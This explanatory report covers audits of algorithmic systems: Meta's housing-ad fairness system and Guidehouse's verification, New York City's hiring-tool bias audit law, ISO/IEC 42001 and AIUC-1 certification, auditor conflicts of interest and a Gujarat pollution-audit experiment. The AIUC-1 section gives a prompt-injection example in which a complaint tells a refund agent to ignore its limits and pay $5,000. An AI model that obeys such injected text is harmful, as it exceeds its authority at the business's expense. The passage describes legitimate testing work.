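A controller then decides, auction by auction, whether to boost the ad. Meta trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulation, where it tried boosts at random and earned a reward when the actual audience moved closer to the eligible one. The controller receives the latest group measurements and a numerical summary of the content and ads the user has interacted with, but never the user's sex or race. Meta acknowledges that these summaries probably correlate with demographic traits. They must, because otherwise boosts based on them could not change the audience's demographic mix. The software measures the audience again after each batch of impressions until the ad ends.

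Ads with few impressions are a problem for this design because they give the system few rounds in which to correct itself. In Meta's illustration, which uses batches of 15 impressions, an ad with 15,000 impressions allows 1,000 rounds, while one with 150 allows only 10. Smaller batches would allow more rounds but weaken the privacy protection. The system also has several goals, and a boost that improves the balance by race can worsen it by sex.

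### Variance and coverage

"Variance" here means the distance between the eligible audience and the actual audience, and is unrelated to the statistical term. It equals half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs, between each group's shares of the two audiences. If half the eligible audience are women but 58 per cent of impressions go to women, the differences are 8 points for women and 8 for men, so the variance is 8 per cent. Moving 8 per cent of the impressions from women to men would restore the balance. This ad would meet the settlement's 10 per cent threshold but not its 5 per cent one.

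For race, the calculation uses four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other. This makes the looser threshold very lenient for minorities. If an eligible audience is 10 per cent Black, but no Black user sees the ad and all their impressions go to white users, the variance is exactly 10 per cent and the ad still passes.

Coverage is the share of housing ads at or below a threshold. The targets rose in stages during 2023 and then stayed fixed. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth review by the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance, gives these results for May to August 2024:

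| Variance threshold | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, but about one in seven of the larger ads missed the looser threshold for race, and nearly a third missed the stricter one. The targets also cover only some of the traits that the Fair Housing Act protects. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the nonprofit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) objects that the system does nothing about discrimination based on disability or national origin, or against people with a particular combination of traits.

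### What Guidehouse could verify

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. Meta also pays Guidehouse, according to Imana and colleagues. This has obvious risks, though the government's veto gives some protection against Meta choosing a lenient reviewer. When the parties announced the targets in January 2023, the Justice Department said that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance and that the court would settle disputes about it.

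Guidehouse received a table with one row for each ad, containing a scrambled identifier, the dates, the eligible and actual impressions for each group, and Meta's own figure for the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage from these counts, and its coverage matched Meta's on all eight measures, with a difference of 0.0 per cent. This match was expected because both applied the same formula to the same numbers, and Guidehouse would have reproduced any mistake Meta had made in counting the impressions.

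Guidehouse needed data on individual users to test the earlier steps, but those data were unavailable. Meta keeps no lasting record of anyone's estimated race, which protects users. Because of storage limits, the full eligible audience for an ad also exists only briefly before the software takes a sample of it. Together, these practices remove most of the evidence an auditor would want, so here governance-by-design made assurance harder.

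Guidehouse instead used synthetic data, inventing 10 million users, with surnames, postal areas and sexes, and 10,000 housing ads shown to them over ten days. Meta ran this data through its own process 30 times, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. The two sets of race totals differed by at most about 0.02 per cent. This is decent evidence that Meta had implemented the agreed method correctly. It is little evidence of whether the method guesses real people's race correctly, because both sides used the same method, and it cannot establish that the impression counts from live ads were accurate.

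But the exercise did find faults. An earlier edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covering January to April of that year, reports that questions about the synthetic results led Meta to discover that its sampling software sometimes returned too few users. Meta replaced the faulty component in January 2024. Guidehouse also reported that Meta had omitted some housing ads from the calculation because advertisers had given them a second label, such as credit. It put them back in, and Meta still passed.

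### Six observations and no change to the result

Guidehouse attached six observations to its verdict for May to August 2024 and concluded that none of them affected the verdict. One favourable observation was that Meta's samples of eligible users looked like random samples. In the synthetic data, women made up 56.66 per cent of the full audience, of Meta's samples and of Guidehouse's samples.

Guidehouse observed two problems in the live data. Some samples of eligible users were still smaller than Meta had requested, and some impressions were left out of the calculation, for instance because Meta did not know the user's sex or postal area, or because the area had fewer than 100 adults. Guidehouse handled both by counting the doubtful ads as failures at both thresholds. These were the ads with serious shortfalls in their samples and those whose impression totals by sex and by race differed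 by more than 20 per cent. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10 per cent threshold fell from 83.8 to 83.0 per cent, still above the target of 80.1. This is the most convincing part of the review, because it would have exposed a result that depended on the doubtful ads.

The remaining observations came from the synthetic data, and Guidehouse's reasons for setting them aside are weaker. It found that coverage measured on a sample can differ from coverage measured on the whole eligible audience. Meta's samples understated coverage by about 0.6 points at the 5 per cent threshold. Guidehouse reasoned that the agreement with the government allowed sampling and that Meta's expected minimum of 4,500 users was large enough, which seems fair.

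It also found that the privacy noise could greatly change the result for a single ad. One invented ad's variance ranged from 3.12 to 14.07 per cent across the 30 runs, so chance alone could make it pass both thresholds or fail both. Most of this cancels out over thousands of ads. But noise can raise coverage if many ads sit just above a threshold. It can also do so if many ads have so few impressions in some group that noise would make the count negative, because the software then replaces the count with zero. Guidehouse ruled out the first possibility by showing that more live ads sat just below the thresholds than just above them. On the second, it argued that a negative number of impressions makes no sense and that the technical literature recommends this correction. Both points are true and show that the practice is normal, but they don't establish that its effect on Meta's figures was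 small.

The size of that effect depends heavily on the data. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first review, used a different synthetic population, in which noise cut coverage at the 5 per cent threshold from 54.2 to 32.9 per cent. In the 2024 test, noise raised coverage by up to 0.6 percentage points.

The sixth observation was that the results depend on the cut-off for assigning race. For ads with at least 300 impressions, raising the cut-off from 50 to 60 per cent increased coverage in the synthetic data by about two points at the looser threshold and reduced it by about two at the stricter one. Guidehouse accepted 50 per cent because it is common practice. Meta had beaten its race targets by between 3.7 and 7.8 points, so effects of this size would probably not have changed the verdict. Four months earlier, though, the narrowest margin was 1.3 points.

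### Academics with $20 ads

Unlike Guidehouse, Imana and colleagues, four researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California, placed ads themselves. They had no more access than any other Meta customer. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Since Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label, they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

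The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, balanced between Black and white people and between men and women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of people who saw an ad, so the researchers arranged the audiences so that a viewer's location revealed their race. With six ads, two traits and three repetitions, they had 36 pairs.

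Variance in all 18 race comparisons fell from above 10 per cent without the system to below 10 per cent with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5. There was less to correct for sex, as 15 of 18 ads were already under 5 per cent. The change was clearest in the hair-product ad, where Black users received 60 to 65 per cent of impressions without the label and 43 to 44 per cent with it.

The variance figures are somewhat circular. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the system switched on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But this does not explain why the hair-product audience moved so far. The experiment remains the best outside evidence that the system changes who sees an ad, and Guidehouse could not have got that evidence from Meta's spreadsheet.

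The same experiment found that ads with the system switched on reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and that reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02 per cent more. The compliance figures include neither effect. Meta had written that the multipliers the system adjusts do not necessarily change what advertisers pay. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. This is known as levelling down, where the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. Imana and colleagues also tried an alternative they call budget-splitting. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so the loss does not seem necessary for fairness.

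### What the targets allow

An ad can meet the targets without reaching people equally, because the formula counts impressions, not people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If half the eligible audience is women, the variance is zero. They recommend counting how many different people see the ad.

Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it had a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could in principle have met its targets by adjusting small ads and leaving the biggest ones unchanged. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used data on nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The rules let 19 per cent of the larger housing ads exceed the 10 per cent threshold for race. If those were the largest 19 per cent, and housing ads vary in size as political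 ads do, they would account for 78.9 per cent of all impressions.

Nobody has shown that Meta did this, and there is some reason to doubt it. The system has more chances to correct a large ad than a small one, and Guidehouse's coverage figures are higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions. But that group has no upper limit, so poor results among the very largest ads could still go unnoticed. Guidehouse could have checked for this without more data from Meta by weighting each ad by its impression count, which it already had. However, its assignment was to verify the agreed measures, which did not include coverage by impressions.

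### Job and credit ads, and the end of oversight

The settlement covered only housing ads. Meta chose to extend the system to employment and credit ads in the United States, and Austin (2023), a Meta vice president, announced the launch in October 2023 in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. The employment and credit ads had no agreed targets, and no reviewer reported on them.

When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as employment or credit, Black users received 55 to 60 per cent of the impressions. That share was much closer to the result without the system than to the result for housing, and the variance stayed above 10 per cent. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, so the finding needs repeating. Still, it suggests that the binding targets had an effect that the technology and Meta's good intentions did not have by themselves.

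Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. There seems to be no public account of what happened then, or of whether Meta still runs the system on housing ads. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last revised in December 2024, but the department last updated the page in January 2025, before the next report would have been due. The court docket at Clearinghouse, current to November 2025, has no entry after January 2023, which suggests that the parties never asked the judge to settle a dispute over the data. If the oversight ended on schedule and nothing replaced it, housing ads now have no binding target and no outside reviewer, like the job and credit ads in the experiment.

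## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to every employer that relies on certain automated tools to fill jobs in the city. Unlike Meta's settlement, which held one company to numerical targets, the law sets none. The city enacted it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

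### Who has to comply

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify applicants, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the department narrowed that phrase to three situations, in which the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The law applies to early screening of CVs as well as to final decisions. A computer must also have determined, at least in part, which inputs the tool uses and how much weight each one gets. A formula whose weights were chosen by a manager is therefore exempt, even if those weights are discriminatory.

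Suppose two firms buy the same CV-scoring program to help choose whom to hire. The first gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between an interview and a reference. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. The second gives the score and the interview 40 per cent each and the reference 20 per cent, so it doesn't need one. Someone applying to both firms has no way of knowing which one needs an audit.

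Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool on them. The notice can be on the employer's website, in the job posting, or in a letter or email. It must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The rule defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. It excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. Employers choose and pay their own auditors, so the audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that auditors don't need the city's approval.

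### The impact ratio

The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. For tools that only give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. The impact ratio is Amsterdam's statistical parity measure written as a ratio, and it can conflict with other measures of fairness in the same way.

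American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio in the example is below 0.8. An employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio, and a higher one doesn't prove the process is fair.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and doesn't require employers to fix any bias an audit finds. In one of the department's worked examples, an audit of a "culture fit" score, three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under this law, an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

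### What the number leaves out

The audit includes no data on how well anyone later did the job, so it cannot distinguish a good test from a lottery. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1, given enough applicants, even though it would be useless for hiring. The audit also cannot show whether a ratio of 0.75 reflects a bias in the tool or a real difference in relevant experience. It omits age and disability, although both are common grounds for discrimination in hiring. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

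The required calculation compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so it can miss a disparity among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the women's ratio for getting an interview is 0.25.

Small samples also cause trouble, as they did in Amsterdam's pilot, because they can make an unbiased tool look biased. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.75. An unbiased tool would select at least 10 more people of one sex than the other about one time in seven. The same selection rates among many thousands of applicants would be much less likely to arise by chance, but the ratio would still be 0.75. The rules let auditors omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids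 some meaningless numbers, but the applicants left out are mainly Indigenous.

Employers that use the same tool may also pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose the tool selects 200 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women at a large firm, but 20 of 50 men and only 10 of 50 women at a small firm. The small firm's ratio is 0.5. In the pooled records, the tool selects 220 of 550 men and 210 of 550 women, a ratio of 0.95. The small firm can publish the pooled result as its bias audit.

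When there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, for which the department set no requirements. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About one report in six used test data. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will show little bias whatever the real tool does, and some had test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

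Most of the audits also lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. The city forbids auditors to infer either, so they could not use the surname method that Meta uses for housing ads. This rule prevents wrong guesses, but the missing data could change an audit's result. If the first example also had 50 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 30 out of 150, or 20 per cent, and their ratio would fall to 0.5. If the tool had selected all 50 women instead, the women's selection rate would be higher than the men's.

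Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent. A published ratio above 0.8 may therefore be very weak evidence that a tool is fair, although these figures don't show that the tools discriminate.

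Auditors interpreted even the formula differently. The highest rate is always the denominator, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

### Looking for the audits

The law relies heavily on publicity. Job seekers are supposed to read the audit results and avoid biased employers, who would then demand better tools. Wright and colleagues tested whether this could work by having 155 student investigators at Cornell University search for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

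The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a visible report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have posted the report on a page that is hard to find, never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a bad result. If a notice seemed to be missing, the employer may have sent it by email, which the students could not see because they didn't apply for the jobs. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are in breach, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

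Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates or offer sought-after internships, so it may not represent the city's employers. But a year later Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

The published audits looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. A published low ratio is evidence that rejected applicants, or the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, could use against the employer. The city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. One employer took down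 a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This result differs less from the previous finding than it seems to. An audit can include up to 23 ratios, many of them for small groups, so at least one low ratio is quite likely even if low ratios are rare overall.

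### What auditors said about the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some of the researchers had taken part in the public consultation on the rules, alongside other civil-society groups. The paper is very critical of the law, but so were many of the interviewees, even though they had a commercial interest in its success.

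Auditors had little trouble with the arithmetic, but getting the data was harder because the law binds the employer, while the vendor that built the tool often holds the records. Vendors worried about trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements also made access harder. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". The same auditor pointed out that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others said that auditors often inferred race or sex from names, despite the ban. One client had no gender data and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

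Auditors also disagreed about what independence required. Some advised clients on how to fix their tools and then audited the same tools, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. Since 2002, American law has barred accountants who audit listed companies from selling those companies certain other services, but Local Law 144 has no similar rule. Some employers had another department of their own do the audit, which seems a clear breach because the city's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who works for the employer.

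Wright and colleagues report from the same interviews that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. These claims are hearsay from people who sell audits, but they would explain why the published ratios look so good.

### The state checks the city's checking

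The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same material.

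The 17 are issues, not companies, and one company may account for several. They concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's. The department used neither its official workbook for such reviews nor the help available from the city's technology office.

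Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. Neither review could therefore have detected an employer that had skipped the audit altogether.

The department relied on complaints to find those employers, but when state auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Few complaints came in, and the department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most callers can't get through and most applicants don't know whether a tool assessed them.

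The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly deadlines and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. But it cited limited resources and declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a way of finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

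WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert to clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. This could mean serious enforcement of Local Law 144, although hiring audits will have to compete for staff with campaigns on pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions. Inspectors will also still have to work with the law's narrow definition of a covered tool.

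### Whether a bad first law is better than none

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like a first pancake, which always comes out badly, but that without it "none of the other pancakes would be better". The law did give auditors paying clients and a reason to develop methods, and some of them have since proposed better requirements. Another auditor said that it had made clients document and discuss their AI systems. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for its New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. The Comptroller could find 17 potential problems only because some employers had published their audits.

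The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that took part in the interviews, is harsher, saying the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Critics mainly blame the definition of a covered tool. During the consultation, civil-society groups warned that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt, while vendors lobbied for a narrow definition. The final rule kept the phrase and defined it narrowly. An employer can now avoid the audit by giving a tool's score slightly less weight, without making the tool any fairer, and nobody outside the organisation has a formal way to challenge its judgement that it is exempt.

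The law's defenders make a stronger case about auditors than about data. New auditors can apply their skills under later laws, and lawmakers elsewhere have since written their own audit requirements. But the published results come from employers that decided the law covered them and then chose to post, so more results of this kind would not show how New York's hiring tools treat people in general.

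Two proposed changes would make violations easier to identify. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers be required to register an audit with the city before they start using a tool. With both changes, an inspector could establish a violation by finding a scoring tool in use with no audit on file.

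## Certificates for AI management, and who pays the auditor

New York's hiring law lets employers choose and pay their own auditors. Companies that build AI also choose and pay their auditors when they want a certificate to show customers, though usually no law requires one. The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advertise that they meet it.

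### What the standard asks of a company

The standard covers a company's "AI management system". Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes this as the parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for responsible AI, along with the processes for achieving them. In practice, it consists of documents, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews, not software. The company decides which of its activities the system will cover, and its senior managers adopt an AI policy. Staff assess the risks of the company's AI and its likely effects on individuals and society, keep records, audit their own work and correct the faults they find. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and incident reporting. The company must state which ones it uses and justify leaving out the rest.

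A bank, a hospital and an AI developer can all use the same standard because it leaves many decisions to them. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A company seeking certification therefore writes many of the criteria for its own audit.

Suppose two companies make software that ranks emergency patients in hospitals. The first decides that it can accept ranking 4 per cent of true emergencies too low, tests every release and files a signed approval. The second sets a limit of 1 per cent, exceeds it once at 1.5 per cent and forgets to record what it did about the problem. The second company's program is safer, but an auditor is more likely to find fault with its management system.

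### From first audit to renewal

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a rulebook for auditing management systems of all kinds. It divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, confirm which activities the certificate will cover and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. The company must correct any serious failure, such as never having audited itself, before it can get the certificate. For minor failures, it only needs an acceptable plan to correct them. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

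A certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and audits the whole system again before the certificate expires. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

An accreditation body, in turn, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. Anthropic (2025) received its certificate from Schellman, an American audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Microsoft (2025) names Mastermind as its certifier and the International Accreditation Service as the accreditation body. The ANSI board granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025.

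ISO/IEC 42006 sets additional requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025, after AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft had already received their certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. Customers had less reason to assume that the earlier auditors understood AI, though those audits weren't necessarily poor, since the certifiers had to satisfy the general rules for certification bodies.

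No one in this chain has to test a model. By contrast, even AAL-1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers, includes sending queries to the system. EY CertifyPoint, a certifier, states on a certificate it issued to Google Cloud that it gives no assurance about how well the certified organisation performs, because such assessments rely on samples. That certificate is for ISO 9001, the much older standard for quality management, but it falls under the same general rulebook.

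### What the developers' certificates cover

The certificates vary widely in scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system that covers its consumer and business products and its models. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft's covers only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and the first AWS certificate covered four services. A customer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" therefore has to find out which products the certificate covers.

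Customers also have to watch for claims that go beyond the certificate. Anthropic lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of its framework. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic has such a process and that its staff follow it, but this doesn't establish that its model, Claude, behaves as intended or that the tests would reveal a dangerous ability. IBM goes further and presents its certificate as validation that Granite, its family of models, "aligns with internationally recognized best practices". This is close to what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, except that here a conclusion about the organisation is applied to its product.

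The certificate still has some value. A company that must name someone responsible for each risk and show an outsider its records every year will probably overlook less. It may also keep the evidence that a later audit of the system would need, which Amsterdam had partly failed to do. European standards bodies have since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, and the Slovenian body, SIST (2026), published its edition in May. Adoption alone doesn't make a certificate proof of compliance with the AI Act, because a standard has that legal effect only if the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

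### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1, a scheme that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is an attempt to certify a product, in this case an AI agent, such as one that answers a shop's customers and issues refunds. One risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a customer might write in a complaint that the agent should ignore its limits and refund $5,000. A tester can send many such messages and count how often the agent obeys.

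Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, gives an independent account in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The scheme has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC does the technical testing itself every quarter, while an outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report once a year. Schellman (2026), the firm that certified Anthropic and IBM, became the first authorised auditor in February. BSI also offers the scheme, combining adversarial testing with a structured audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

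Many business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. OpenAI has one for its business products. AIUC-1 supplements SOC 2 by covering prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, which SOC 2 doesn't cover. Some audit firms, including Sensiba, offer both. A supplier with SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 can show that outsiders have looked at its general controls, its management of AI and the behaviour of at least one agent.

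The last of these is the most informative about behaviour, but it has gaps. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which one to submit. Zeltser warns that a certificate for "the agent" that doesn't specify its tools, model version and data probably won't cover what the customer uses. Documents alone can satisfy some safety and society controls. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so a customer who wants newer evidence has to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, as Sensiba notes, so two certificates from the same year may rest on different criteria.

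### When the client chooses the examiner

A certifier that fails a company may lose it as a client. The company pays the fee, mainly wants the certificate and can hire another certifier next time. The company's customers would gain from a tougher audit, but they don't choose the certifier.

The general rulebook addresses part of this problem by barring certifiers from advising clients on the management systems they certify. Some of New York's bias auditors, by comparison, felt free to advise the companies they audited. Accreditors also check whether certifiers are impartial. But the company still chooses and pays its certifier, whereas Meta needed the government's consent before Guidehouse could review its housing ads. IBM writes that it obtained its certificate in under three months with no failures to correct, and praises its "trusted, long-term relationship with Schellman". The announcement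 doesn't show whether this clean result reflects a well-run company or an easy audit.

AIUC has further conflicts of interest because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the certified companies. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and inflated ratings contributed to the crash. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss.

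That argument is reasonable for insured losses, because an insurer that certifies careless companies will have to pay their claims. But the insurer can charge a careless company a higher premium instead of refusing the certificate, and it has little financial reason to look for harms that its policies don't cover. If an AI agent treats some customers unfairly and none of them files a claim, the insurer loses nothing.

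In 2026 an anonymous writer made far more serious accusations against Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold AI-powered help with SOC 2 and American and European privacy rules. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the writer accused Delve of producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and outsourcing certifications to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Several clients, including the software company Lovable, said they were moving to competitors. The accusations don't concern ISO/IEC 42001, and an anonymous exposé is weak evidence on its own. But if the claims are true, Delve's clients may have unknowingly shown their own customers worthless reports.

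### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists had mostly studied this conflict of interest in theory. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested it in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

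Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors could hardly have been taking all the measurements they reported. The rules nonetheless looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and new approval every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

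Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a different system. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
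- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups with an independent measurement. Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a dangerous form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

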